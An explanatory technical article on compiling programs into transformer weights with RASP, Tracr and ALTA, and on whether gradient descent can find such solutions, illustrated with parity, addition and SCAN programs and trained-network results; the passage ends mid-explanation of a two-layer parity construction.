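# Whether gradient descent can find known compiled transformer solutions

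## What it means for training to find a known program

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and produces another; large language models are transformers. What a transformer does depends on its weights, the numbers it multiplies by and adds as it processes its input. Normally, a training algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the network's outputs match a collection of examples. For simple tasks, a person can instead write a program, such as one that sorts a short list, and use a compiler to translate it directly into weights. The resulting network, called a compiled solution, runs a known procedure exactly. This proves that the architecture can carry out the procedure, but not that training would ever find it. Whether training would find it depends partly on what counts as finding it.

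### Inside a transformer

The input is a sequence of tokens, which may be words, characters or single bits. The network turns each token into a vector, often adding a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each position then has its own vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones.

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for every position, and compares each query with all the keys. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into proportions that sum to 1. With $x$ for the matrix of residual vectors, one row per position, the proportions are

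$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(xW_Q)(xW_K)^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are weight matrices and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The head then takes the average of the other positions' contents in those proportions and adds it to the stream. The second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. In its plainest form it computes $\sigma(xW_1)W_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The intermediate values, between $W_1$ and $W_2$, are the hidden units.

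Each layer usually has its own weights. With layer-wise weight sharing, the network applies the same layer repeatedly, like a loop in a program repeating its body. A Universal Transformer does this, and the number of repetitions may depend on the input.

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on the training examples. The weights start as random numbers, which is called random initialization. Gradient descent computes whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in those directions. It repeats this many thousands of times. Because it uses only the slope at the current point, it can stop at a minimum (a point from which every small move raises the loss) even when much better weights exist elsewhere.

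### From RASP to compiled weights

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer layer. Elementwise operations change the value at each position independently and correspond to the MLP. A "select" operation marks, for each position, which positions satisfy some condition, and "aggregate" averages the values there. Together they correspond to an attention head. For example, to count how often each letter of a word occurs, a RASP program selects for every position all positions with the same letter and counts them, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 for "hello". Weiss and colleagues could determine from such a program how many layers and heads a transformer would need, but they did not derive the weights. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input.

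Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built the missing compiler, Tracr. It represents the program as a graph of operations, lists the values that each operation can produce, and translates each operation into an MLP block or an attention block. It then assigns the blocks to layers, gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, and writes out the matrices. One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are an "x". The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 dimensions, 12 of which only hold the input, and uses one MLP and one attention head to compute the result. Lindner and colleagues say that training could in principle reach such weights, without claiming that it would. They built Tracr to give interpretability researchers, who try to work out what networks compute internally, networks whose workings they already knew.

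*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) added the missing loops with a compiler that writes programs into transformers with shared layers. Compiled networks still differ somewhat from ordinary transformers. Tracr and ALTA both leave out layer normalization, a rescaling step that most transformers include. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026), which compiles exact circuits into already trained language models without gradient steps, lists further assumptions of RASP and Tracr that don't hold for current models, including absolute position encodings and bias terms in the MLP.

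### Expressible and learnable

A function is expressible by an architecture if some setting of the weights computes it. It is learnable if a stated training procedure, on stated data, reaches weights that compute it, including on inputs outside the training set. Unlike expressibility, learnability depends on the data, the loss, the starting weights and the optimizer as well as the architecture. A claim that transformers can learn a function is therefore incomplete unless it specifies these conditions.

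Most theory has dealt with expressibility, as *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes in its survey of the field. The gap between what a transformer can express and what it can learn by gradient descent can be wide. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) gives the example of functions that apply several steps in succession, which transformers express easily but many experiments have found hard to learn by gradient methods.

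*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) roughly assumes that short programs are easy to learn, and takes short RASP programs as a guide to what transformers represent easily. It studies length generalization, meaning correct answers on inputs longer than any seen in training. The resulting conjecture is that if a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on short inputs will also get longer ones right. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) doubts that a program is learnable just because it is short. It accepts that a small transformer might happen to find a short program, but argues that a large one with random weights would start out mixing a great many computations chaotically, and that the existence of a short program would not make that program easy to reach. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers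 to RASP*, add that the theory behind the conjecture shows what transformers can compute, but does not establish whether trained ones compute it that way.

### Same weights, same algorithm, same outputs

If training succeeds on a task that has a compiled solution, there are at least three standards for judging whether it found that solution.

The strictest asks for the same weights. Taken literally this is hopeless, because many settings of the weights define exactly the same function. Hidden units are interchangeable, as *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) explains: anyone can reorder them and reorder the next matrix to match, and no output changes. An MLP with only seven hidden units already has 5,040 such orderings. Attention allows even more freedom. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) shows that one can multiply the query matrix by the inverse of any invertible matrix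 $g$ and the key matrix by the transpose of $g$. The two changes cancel in the product that determines the attention scores:

$$(W_Q g^{-1})(W_K g^T)^T = W_Q g^{-1} g W_K^T = W_Q W_K^T$$

So the sensible version of this standard is the same weights up to symmetries of this kind.

Under a looser standard, the trained network only has to implement the same algorithm, whatever its weights. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six programs by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. From each program they generated 100 networks with different architectures and weights, and all 600 scored at least 96% on the task. Accuracy therefore barely distinguished the programs, but the networks' internal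 representations did. On a scale where 1 means that two groups of networks cannot be distinguished by their representations, pairs of different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01.

Whether two networks run the same algorithm depends on how finely one describes the algorithm. Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled sorting network into a smaller residual stream. They froze the compiled weights, trained only the projection that compressed the stream, and penalized any departure from the original's layer-by-layer values. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8 (1 would mean that they point in the same direction). The discrepancy came from a single variable, the position to which each token should move. The compiled network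 stored it as a separate dimension for each possible position, while the compressed one apparently stored it as a single number. For each token, both networks count the smaller tokens and then move the token into place. Whether they are the same program depends on whether the description includes how the position is stored, so any claim that training has found an algorithm has to specify the level of description.

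The weakest standard is that the network's outputs match the known program's. A match on the training range is little evidence of how the network gets its answers. Weiss and colleagues' RASP program for sorting needed two layers, but they found that one-layer transformers also reached at least 99% accuracy. The smaller network's fairly uniform attention suggests that it counted how often each symbol occurred and wrote out the sorted list from the counts, which works because the alphabet is small. A match outside the training range is better evidence but still not conclusive, since two different algorithms can both be correct on every input. Matching weights guarantee a matching algorithm, and a matching algorithm guarantees matching outputs, but the converses are false.

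### Two ways to compute parity

The parity task is a simple example of all this. Given a string of 0s and 1s, the network must determine whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Researchers often use this task partly because, as *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) points out, flipping any bit flips the answer. A network that ignores one position will be wrong whenever that position holds a 1.

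One procedure works through the string from left to right to find whether the number of 1s is even or odd. Each position starts with its own input bit. At each step, beginning with the second position, the next position compares its bit with its left neighbour's result and becomes 0 if they are equal or 1 if they differ. For the string 1, 0, 1, the second position becomes 1 because its 0 differs from the first position's 1, and the third then becomes 0 because both bits are 1. The last position holds 0, so the number of 1s is even. In the version that Shaw and colleagues wrote, each step takes one layer, so a string of $N$ bits takes $N-1$ layers.

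The other procedure counts the 1s and takes the remainder after division by 2. Shaw and colleagues fit this into a single layer by putting a start marker in front of the string and having an attention head average over the marker and all the 1s. The marker has the value 1 and every other position has the value 0, so the average for a string with $n$ ones is $1/(n+1)$. The MLP can recover $n$ from this average and look up whether it is odd or even. For 1, 0, 1, the head outputs 1/3, so $n = 2$ and the answer is again "even".

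On strings of up to 20 bits, both procedures give the right answer every time, so training accuracy is 100% with either one. Carrying a bit requires a rule for four combinations of two bits, and short strings contain all four. Counting requires a table with one entry for each possible count, and the training strings contain no examples of counts above 20. A network that had learned to count from these strings could handle a 30-bit string with twelve 1s, but it would have learned no entry for twenty-five 1s. A network that had learned to carry the bit could continue past position 20, provided that it has enough layers and locates the neighbour by relative position ("one to the left"). If every position has its own learned vector instead, the training strings never use the vector for position 21, and the network fails to carry the bit past that point.

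Testing on longer strings, especially those with more 1s, can reveal a difference between the procedures that doesn't appear in the training score. When Shaw and colleagues trained transformers on inputs and outputs alone, the networks behaved much more like the counter. But this test works only because learning from short strings leaves the counter's table incomplete. The fully compiled versions of both procedures were correct on all the strings tested, up to 40 bits, so their outputs on those strings were identical and could not be used to tell them apart.

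### Five questions in place of one

When training fails on a task like this, an experimenter without a known solution cannot tell why. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* gives two possible explanations: good weights may exist but the shape of the loss keeps gradient descent from finding them, or there may be no weights that compute the function. A compiled solution rules out the second explanation, but only for architectures that can run it. An 8-layer network cannot carry a bit along 20 positions at one position per layer, so its failure to learn that procedure needs no further explanation. If a 40-layer network with shared weights and relative positions fails, it is much less plausible that the architecture is incapable of the procedure.

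With that explanation gone, "can training find it?" still runs together five questions, and they are easier to answer in this order.

1. Do the data determine the program? Strings of up to 20 bits fit both parity procedures. A network that ends up counting has made no error that its training set could reveal, and a better optimizer would not help.

2. Are the compiled weights a minimum of the loss? If some small change to them lowers the loss, gradient descent will move away from the compiled solution even when it starts there.

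3. Does the objective prefer them? A task can have many minima that fit the examples equally well. A penalty on large weights, or any other term in the objective, then ranks them, and it may rank the compiled solution below some cruder competitor.

4. Do they survive further training? Being a minimum is a statement about very small moves. Real training takes larger and noisier steps, sometimes on new data, and these can carry the weights out of a shallow minimum.

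5. Does a random start lead to them? The compiled weights could pass every other test and still lie in a region that gradient descent, starting from random numbers, practically never enters.

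## How ALTA turns a program into weights

All five questions concern one particular setting of a transformer's weights. ALTA ("A Language for Transformer Analysis") produces this setting from a short Python program with three parts: a list of variables, a list of attention heads, and a function that updates the variables. Shaw and colleagues built an interpreter, which runs the program step by step as ordinary code, and a compiler, which converts it into weights. For every input, the compiled network should give the same output as the interpreter, up to rounding errors.

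The compiled network is an encoder. Every position can attend to every other position, and the network produces its whole output at once, with one output symbol for each input symbol. A chatbot writes one token at a time and can use its earlier tokens to store intermediate results, but an ALTA program has to keep all its intermediate results in the residual stream.

### Variables as blocks of the residual stream

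The parity program uses four two-valued variables at each position. `parity` holds the result so far, and `done` records whether that result is final. `parity_left` and `done_left` hold copies of the left neighbour's values. The compiler gives each variable its own block of the residual stream, with one dimension for each possible value. To store a value, the network puts a 1 in that value's dimension and a 0 in the others, an arrangement known as one-hot encoding. For example, a position with `parity` = 0, `parity_left` = 1, `done` = 0 and `done_left` = 1 has the vector

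$$z = (\underbrace{1, 0}_{\text{parity}},\ \underbrace{0, 1}_{\text{parity left}},\ \underbrace{1, 0}_{\text{done}},\ \underbrace{0, 1}_{\text{done left}})$$

A block can also be empty, with zeros in all its dimensions. `parity_left` and `done_left` start out empty, because no attention head has copied anything into them yet.

Variables with a fixed list of values, like these four, are categorical. ALTA also has numerical variables, which store a real number in a single dimension, and set variables, whose blocks can hold several 1s at once.

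The starting values come from embedding tables, which have one row for each possible input symbol and, if the program uses position numbers, one row for each position. In the parity program, the row for the symbol 1 has a 1 in the dimension that stands for `parity` = 1. The network adds the symbol's row to the position's row, if there is one, to get the position's initial vector.

### Attention heads as lookups

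The programmer defines an attention head by naming a query, a key and a value variable. At each position, the head selects all positions whose key equals the current position's query and writes their value into an output variable that no other head may use.

In one version of the parity program, each position also stores its own number in `idx` and its left neighbour's number in `idx_left`. A head uses `idx_left` as the query, `idx` as the key and `parity` as the value to copy the left neighbour's parity into `parity_left`. A second head with the same query and key does the same for `done`.

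The query matrix picks out the `idx_left` block and the key matrix picks out the `idx` block. The dot product of these two one-hot vectors is 1 if they hold the same value and 0 if they don't. The compiler scales the weights by a constant $\lambda$, 100 by default, so that a match scores at least 100 and every other position scores 0. After the softmax, each position that doesn't match gets at most $e^{-100}$ of the attention, or about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. The head's weighted average is therefore almost exactly the matching position's value, and two further matrices move it into the `parity_left` block.

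A head that copies a categorical variable has to select exactly one position. If it selected one position with parity 0 and another with parity 1, the average would be (0.5, 0.5), which doesn't encode any value. The interpreter treats such a result as undefined and stops with an error if the program uses it. Heads that work on numerical variables can select any number of positions and return the average.

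The programmer can also restrict a head to a fixed offset, such as one place to the left. The compiler implements this with relative position biases, which add a number to each attention score based only on the offset between the two positions, so the head doesn't need their absolute positions.

### Rules as hidden units

Each layer of the parity program updates a position only if that position isn't done and its left neighbour is. The layer sets the position's `parity` to 1 if the two positions' parities differ and to 0 if they are equal, then marks the position as done.

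The compiler needs this function as a set of transition rules. Each is an if-then rule that changes one variable when all its conditions hold. Since the MLP's output adds to the residual stream, a value stays as it is unless some rule changes it. There is no need for a rule about neighbours with parity 0, for instance, because they leave the result unchanged. One rule that the program does need is:

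> If `done` = 0, `done_left` = 1, `parity_left` = 1 and `parity` = 0, set `parity` = 1.

Each rule becomes one hidden unit of the MLP. Shaw and colleagues write vectors as columns, so the matrices stand to their left, and the MLP with its residual connection computes

$$z' = z + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 z + b), \qquad \sigma(g) = \max(0, \min(1, g))$$

The function $\sigma$ is a clipped ReLU: it replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. The rule's row of $W_1$ has a 1 for each of its four conditions and zeros elsewhere. With the dimensions in the same order as before, this row is

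$$(1, 0,\ 0, 1,\ 1, 0,\ 0, 1)$$

Multiplying the row by $z$ gives the number of conditions that hold. The bias, the matching entry of $b$, is 1 minus the total number of conditions, here $1 - 4 = -3$. For the example vector $z$ above, all four conditions hold, so the unit receives $4 - 3 = 1$ and outputs 1. If `parity` were already 1, only three conditions would hold, and the unit would receive $3 - 3 = 0$ and output 0. If only two held, it would receive $-1$, which the clipped ReLU also turns into 0. The hidden unit is therefore 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise.

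The rule's column of $W_2$ has $-1$ in the dimension for `parity` = 0, $+1$ in the dimension for `parity` = 1, and zeros elsewhere. Adding this column to $z$ changes the `parity` block from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so `parity` is now 1.

The whole update function takes seven rules.

| Conditions | Bias | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `done` = 0, `done_left` = 1, `parity_left` = 1, `parity` = 0 | −3 | `parity` changes from 0 to 1 |
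| `done` = 0, `done_left` = 1, `parity_left` = 1, `parity` = 1 | −3 | `parity` changes from 1 to 0 |
| `done` = 0, `done_left` = 1 | −1 | `done` changes from 0 to 1 |
| `parity_left` = 0 | 0 | `parity_left` becomes empty |
| `parity_left` = 1 | 0 | `parity_left` becomes empty |
| `done_left` = 0 | 0 | `done_left` becomes empty |
| `done_left` = 1 | 0 | `done_left` becomes empty |

The four rules that empty a block are needed because attention adds to the residual stream and can't overwrite it. If `parity_left` still held (0, 1) from the previous layer when the head added another (0, 1), the block would contain (0, 2), and the 2 would count as two satisfied conditions. It could make up for a condition that fails, and a rule would apply when it shouldn't.

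All the rules use the values from the start of the MLP step, so marking the position as done doesn't interfere with updating its parity. In the example, four hidden units are active at once. One sets `parity`, one sets `done`, and two empty the copied values. Two rules must never change the same variable at the same time, because both changes would be added.

Programs with numerical or set variables need two more MLP layers before these to convert the variables into one-hot form. The compiler's general MLP therefore has four layers, though the parity rules need only two.

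The size of the network depends on how the programmer states the rules. Tracr, the earlier compiler for RASP programs, turns a function of several variables into a lookup table that covers every combination of their values. To check whether a five-letter string is in a list of 1,000 words, such a table needs $26^5$ entries, nearly 12 million, while a set of rules needs only 1,000, one for each word. ALTA can derive the rules automatically by running the update function on every combination of values, but this quickly becomes infeasible as programs grow. The programmer can instead write the rules directly and mention only the variables that matter in each case, which nearly always gives a smaller set.

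### A run on the input 1, 0, 1

The version of the program with position numbers counts positions from 0. It marks position 0 as done from the start because the bit there is already the parity of all bits up to that point. The other two positions begin with `done` = 0.

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | parity 1, done | parity 0, not done | parity 1, not done |
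| After layer 1 | parity 1, done | parity 1, done | parity 1, not done |
| After layer 2 | parity 1, done | parity 1, done | parity 0, done |

In layer 1, attention copies position 0's values to position 1, which now has `parity_left` = 1 and `done_left` = 1. This is the case in the worked rule, so position 1's `parity` changes from 0 to 1 and its `done` becomes 1. Position 2 receives `done_left` = 0 from position 1, so its `parity` and `done` stay the same.

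In layer 2, position 2 receives `parity_left` = 1 and `done_left` = 1. Its own parity is 1, so the rule that changes 1 to 0 applies, and its `done` becomes 1. Position 1 also receives its neighbour's values again, but they have no effect because its `done` is already 1. Without the `done` variable, the same rule would change position 1's correct answer to 0, because its new parity and its neighbour's are both 1.

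The program's halting condition is `done` = 1, so the network stops once every position meets it, here after two layers. An output matrix then selects the `parity` blocks, which hold 1, 1, 0. The last entry, 0, is the answer for the whole string, which has an even number of 1s. A longer string runs through the same layer more times.

### Three programs for parity

Shaw and colleagues wrote three parity programs. Two of them carry the parity along the string as just described, but differ in how each position finds its left neighbour.

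Sequential (Absolute) is the version with position numbers. Its seven rules don't depend on the length of the string, but `idx` and `idx_left` each need one dimension for every possible position. For strings of up to 40 bits, they take up 80 dimensions of the residual stream, ten times as many as the other four variables together. The programmer also has to set a maximum length in advance, because the compiler must write an embedding for each position.

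Sequential (Relative) uses heads that always attend one place to the left. It has no position numbers, and a start marker at the front of the string replaces the position that is done from the beginning. The compiled network has two attention heads and seven hidden units, and the same weights work for strings of any length if the layer can repeat enough times.

Sum + Modulo is the one-layer counting procedure, whose attention head returns the average $1/(n+1)$ for a string with $n$ ones. The MLP has to turn this number into a parity. In ALTA, the programmer lists the values that a numerical variable may take, called buckets, and the MLP rounds the variable to the nearest one. Each possible count needs its own bucket, so more ones require more rules. For strings with up to 20 ones, 31 rules are enough. That total is consistent with ten rules that set `parity` to 1 for the odd counts, plus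 21 that empty the head's output for the counts from 0 to 20. The buckets also get closer together as the count rises. The averages for 1 and 2 ones are 0.5 and 0.333, while those for 39 and 40 ones are 0.025 and about 0.0244.

| Program | Layers | Rules | What grows with the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential (Relative) | About one per symbol | 7 | Number of layers |
| Sequential (Absolute) | About one per symbol | 7 | Number of layers, size of the position blocks |
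| Sum + Modulo | 1 | 31 for up to 20 ones | Number of rules |

The two sequential programs have the same number of rules, while Sum + Modulo has the most rules but the fewest layers. Which program is simplest therefore depends on the measure of simplicity, and it isn't obvious which measure, if any, gradient descent favours.

### Addition

The addition program takes an input such as "34+56", with a marker at each end, and uses the schoolbook method to write the sum, 90, at the positions of the second number. Three variables act as pointers, each equal to 1 at one position and 0 at all others. They mark the current digit of the first number, the current digit of the second number, and the position where the next digit of the sum goes.

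In the first layer, the rules set the pointers to the last digits, using the symbol to the right of each position to identify them. In the next layer, attention heads fetch the digits 4 and 6, and the MLP computes 4 + 6 = 10, writes 0 and carries 1. At the same time, the pointers move one place to the left. The following layer adds 3 + 5 + 1 and writes 9. Once the first number's pointer reaches the start marker, the program writes the final carry and halts. Every position computes the same sum and keeps its own copy of the carry, so no attention head moves the carry between positions. Only the position with the output pointer stores the digit.

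The compiled network has six attention heads and 884 hidden units, one for each rule. It needs so many rules partly because an MLP made of rules can't add, so it has to treat each combination of digits and carry as a separate case. The number of rules doesn't grow with the length of the numbers, but adding two numbers of up to $N$ digits takes $N + 2$ layers. Shaw and colleagues tested the compiled network on pairs of numbers with 1 to 50 digits, and it got every sum right.

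### SCAN

SCAN is a benchmark that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018 to test whether networks can recombine familiar words in new ways. The task is to translate a command in simple English into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump twice and look left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN LOOK. The examples can be split into training and test sets in several ways. In the length split, the test examples are longer than the training examples. In the Maximum Compound Divergence (MCD) splits, the test examples combine familiar words in patterns that are rare or absent in training. Transformers have done badly on both kinds of split unless researchers added a symbolic method, such as one that breaks up the commands or generates extra training data.

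Shaw and colleagues' program first works out the grammatical structure of the command with a shift-reduce parser, a standard tool for reading programming languages. The parser keeps a stack of symbols and repeats two actions. "Shift" moves the next word onto the stack. When the top of the stack matches a grammar rule, "reduce" replaces the matching symbols with a single one and records the rule. For "jump twice", the parser shifts "jump", reduces it to a phrase, shifts "twice", and reduces the phrase and "twice" to a larger phrase. The recorded rules form a tree, and the second half of the program walks through it to write out the actions.

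A transformer has no stack, so the program builds one from extra "memory" tokens added to the input. Each memory token has room for a stack symbol and a grammar rule, and the program uses pointers to track the top of the stack and the next unread word. Each parsing action takes one layer, in which attention heads use the pointers as queries to fetch the top three stack symbols and the next word. Every position then determines the same action, but only the positions that the pointers mark change what they store.

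The compiled network has 13 attention heads and fewer than 2,000 hidden units, even though the program's variables could in theory take more than $10^{60}$ combinations of values, too many to store in a lookup table. The network translates every example in the SCAN dataset correctly. The longest examples can take up to 512 layers with this program, but Shaw and colleagues think there are probably ways to use fewer.

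ALTA can in principle express much more complex programs than these examples. Shaw and colleagues also compiled an interpreter for SUBLEQ, a language whose single instruction subtracts one memory value from another and jumps to a different instruction if the result is zero or negative. With unlimited memory, SUBLEQ can express any computation. The compiled interpreter executes one instruction every three layers, compared with nine in an earlier hand-built design, but it needs a wider network. Its number of hidden units grows with the cube of the number of values a memory cell can hold, so 100 possible values require on the order of a million units, while the earlier design's width grows only with the logarithm of the number of values. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) used ALTA to show that a transformer can emulate a Turing machine,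 the standard mathematical model of a general computer, within given limits on time and memory. They add that this can be inefficient because it doesn't use a transformer's ability to compute in parallel and with real numbers.

### How compiled networks differ from trained ones

The worked rule shows why compiling is easier without layer normalization, the rescaling step that ALTA leaves out. The bias of −3 only works if each satisfied condition adds exactly 1 to the sum. If rescaling halved the residual stream vector, four satisfied conditions would add up to 2, the unit would receive $2 - 3 = -1$, and the rule would never apply. If rescaling doubled the vector, two satisfied conditions would be enough to trigger the rule.

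This would be easy to repair for the parity programs with only categorical variables. Their vectors always contain the same number of 1s when they reach the MLP, so the rescaling factor would be constant and the compiler could correct for it. Numerical and set variables make the factor depend on the data. The problem is far worse in a pretrained language model, where, according to *A CPU Inside an LLM*, the factor varies more than 250-fold and no single MLP layer of the type these models use, gated and without biases, can apply a fixed threshold at every scale. That paper's compiler therefore spreads the operation over two successive layers.

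Attention in a compiled network is spread equally over the selected positions, with almost no weight on the others. Softmax produces exactly this pattern only in the limit of infinitely large scores, which is one reason a compiled network matches its program only approximately. Trained heads can also split attention unevenly, such as 70 to 30 between two positions, and an algorithm that relies on such a split has no direct counterpart in ALTA.

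ALTA also limits how programs can use numbers, because its rules can only respond to the buckets of values that a programmer has listed. David Chiang and Peter Cholak had already found a parity network that needs only two layers at any length, though it requires more numerical precision as the strings get longer. Shaw and colleagues didn't use this algorithm because an ALTA version would need more rules as the strings get longer. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of research on language models and compilers, finds that compilers from programs to network weights in general are still significantly limited in the scale of the programs and the variety of operations.

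Compiled weights also fill only a small part of the space of possible weights. In the rule layers, every entry of $W_1$ is 0 or 1, every entry of $W_2$ is −1, 0 or 1, and the biases are whole numbers. For the parity rules, the parts of the two matrices that deal with the four main variables have 112 entries, of which only 24 are nonzero. Nothing pushes gradient descent from random initial weights toward such sparse, whole-number matrices, even if it finds the same algorithm. A trained network might spread a variable over many dimensions, or one rule over many hidden units.

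ALTA is designed for programs with one definite answer and has little support for probabilities. The compiled parity network ends with a block such as (0, 1), and a softmax over these two numbers gives the right answer a probability of $e/(e+1)$, or about 73%. This doesn't affect accuracy, because the network outputs the more probable symbol. But cross-entropy, the usual loss for such tasks, falls as the probability of the right answer rises, so multiplying the output weights by 10 would lower the loss without changing any answer. The weights ALTA produces therefore aren't a minimum of plain cross-entropy, even when the program is always right.

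The architectures don't match exactly either. The transformers that Shaw and colleagues trained on parity had 512 dimensions in the residual stream and 2,048 hidden units, with a smooth activation function, GeLU, instead of the clipped ReLU. This difference in activation functions probably doesn't seriously limit the network's ability to express the program. Two ordinary ReLU units can reproduce a clipped one, since $\sigma(g) = \max(0, g) - \max(0, g - 1)$, and a GeLU unit with large enough weights behaves almost like a ReLU. A network like the trained ones could therefore imitate the seven rules closely, but with different weights. For SCAN, Shaw and colleagues accordingly say only that the program is expressible "for a similar class of Transformers" to the ones they trained.

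## Training on inputs and outputs alone

Shaw and colleagues' compiled parity network proves that a small transformer with shared layers can carry a bit along a string of any length. They also trained ordinary transformers on parity from random weights with end-to-end supervision, meaning that the training examples contained only the input strings and the correct final answers.

### Eight transformers trained on parity

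Shaw and colleagues trained models on strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of up to 40. Both sets had roughly the same number of examples for each count of 1s. Without this balance, the test set would have had almost no strings with very few or very many 1s, since more than 99% of random 40-bit strings have between 10 and 30.

The networks had 8 or 40 layers, shared or separate weights, and relative or absolute positions, which makes eight combinations. Each network trained for 50,000 steps. Guessing would score about 50%.

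| Layers | Weights | Positions | Up to 20 bits | More than 20 bits | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Separate | Relative | 100% | 60% | 51% |
| 8 | Shared | Relative | 100% | 65% | 52% |
| 40 | Separate | Relative | 100% | 55% | 51% |
| 40 | Shared | Relative | 100% | 54% | 48% |
| 8 | Separate | Absolute | 100% | 49% | 50% |
| 8 | Shared | Absolute | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| 40 | Separate | Absolute | 100% | 50% | 51% |
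| 40 | Shared | Absolute | 100% | 52% | 51% |

All eight networks were perfect on strings of the lengths they had trained on and at chance on strings with more than 20 ones. Shaw and colleagues give one figure per configuration and no measure of how much it would vary between random starts, so differences of a few points may mean nothing.

### Which networks could have run the program

Most of these networks could not realistically have learned the sequential program. Eight layers are too few to run it even on the 20-bit training strings, so the 8-layer networks must have achieved their perfect training scores with some other procedure.

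The networks with absolute positions have untrained vectors for the later positions, so their scores of 49% to 52% on longer strings are expected and are not evidence of a weak optimizer.

A network with 40 separate layers could hold 40 copies of the same rules, but it would have to learn each copy individually. Strings of 20 bits need only about 20 copies, so examples of that length don't train the remaining layers to carry a bit.

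That leaves the network with 40 shared layers and relative positions. The layer that carries the bit from position 5 to position 6 would also carry it from position 35 to position 36, and 40 layers are just enough for 40 bits. Each layer has 6 attention heads and 2,048 hidden units, while the compiled program needs only 2 heads and 7 hidden units. The network scored 54% on long strings and 48% on strings with more than 20 ones.

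Even the 54% result may come from an architecture slightly different from the compiled one. In their 2025 work on description length, Shaw and colleagues needed a trainable transformer that could also hold the compiled parity weights, so they used one with 42 layers. They found that a shallow network could learn parity without layer normalization, but they could not train one with 40 or more layers without some form of normalization. ALTA's compiled networks have no normalization.

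### A counter with missing entries

The failure is much easier to understand when the test results are sorted by the number of ones. According to Shaw and colleagues, the relative-position networks did better than chance on long strings only because some long strings contain no more ones than the training strings did.

On strings with more than 20 ones, accuracy swings between 0% and 100% as the number of ones increases, because each network gives the same answer to every string once the count is slightly above 20. A network that always answers "even" is right about all strings with 24 ones and wrong about all strings with 25, so its accuracy averages about 50% across counts.

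The one-layer counting program, Sum + Modulo, behaves in much the same way if its table stops at 20. Its `parity` variable starts at 0 and no rule changes it for counts above 20, so the program outputs "even" for all of them. Shaw and colleagues conclude that end-to-end training produced behaviour like that of the counting program. The evidence comes entirely from the four relative-position networks, since those with absolute positions were at chance on long strings whatever the count.

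It would be going too far to say that the trained networks contain the counting program. For one thing, they are poor counters. The compiled counter ignores zeros, so it handles a familiar count equally well at any length, whereas the trained networks got worse as the strings got longer. A rough calculation gives an idea of the gap. On the same test, a network that Shaw and colleagues trained on the counting program's intermediate values scored 78% on strings of more than 20 bits and 50% on those with more than 20 ones. If it was right about every long string with a familiar count, such strings made up about 56% of the long ones, because

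$$0.56 \times 100\% + 0.44 \times 50\% = 78\%$$

On that assumption, the 8-layer network with shared weights got about 75% of the long strings with familiar counts right. The two 40-layer networks got just under 60%, which isn't far above guessing.

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) more directly tests counting when the counts are familiar from training. It trains transformers on a bounded version of parity, in which a string is correct if it has an even number of a certain symbol and no more than $2k$ of them. The training strings are long enough to reach this threshold, so a network with a complete table of counts could use it at any length. The transformers still failed on longer strings. They generalized well on related tasks that depend on a count or a majority rather than on whether a number is odd or even.

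One possible explanation is that trained networks include the zeros in their average, while the compiled counter leaves them out. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* predicts that an ordinary transformer could learn parity by largely ignoring positions, so that its first layer would average all the inputs. Five ones among 10 bits and ten ones among 20 bits would then both give 0.5, though 5 is odd and 10 is even. The network would have to combine the average with the length, and it could make errors at an unfamiliar length even when the count is familiar. That would fit the decline with length, but this explanation remains a guess because Shaw and colleagues compared only outputs.

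The constant answer above 20 ones is also weak evidence of a table. Many networks that compute some smooth function of the count would level off outside the training range, even without anything like a table.

### Counting in two layers

Sum + Modulo needs a longer table for every increase in the maximum count, and no choice of weights can avoid this within one layer. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* proves that no single-layer transformer computes parity at all lengths. The proof uses the number of the $n$ bits that would change the output if flipped, averaged over all strings. This number is always $n$ for parity, but for a one-layer transformer the average can grow only slightly faster than $\sqrt{n}$, so on long enough strings some flips that should change the network's output do not.

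*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) presents a hand-constructed two-layer network that counts the ones in a string and determines whether the count is odd or even, without using a table. If the string has $k$ ones, the network finds position $k$ and checks whether that position is odd or even.

The input starts with a marker at position 0, and $n$ is the total length including the marker. Each position $i$ receives two position values, $i/n$ and a number that is $+1$ at even positions and $-1$ at odd ones. In the first layer, an attention head averages over the whole string, which gives every position the values $k/n$ and $1/n$. The MLP then uses three ReLU units to compute

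$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\max(0, k-i-1) - 2\max(0, k-i) + \max(0, k-i+1)\Big]$$

This is $1/n$ where $i = k$ and 0 everywhere else, so exactly one position is now marked.

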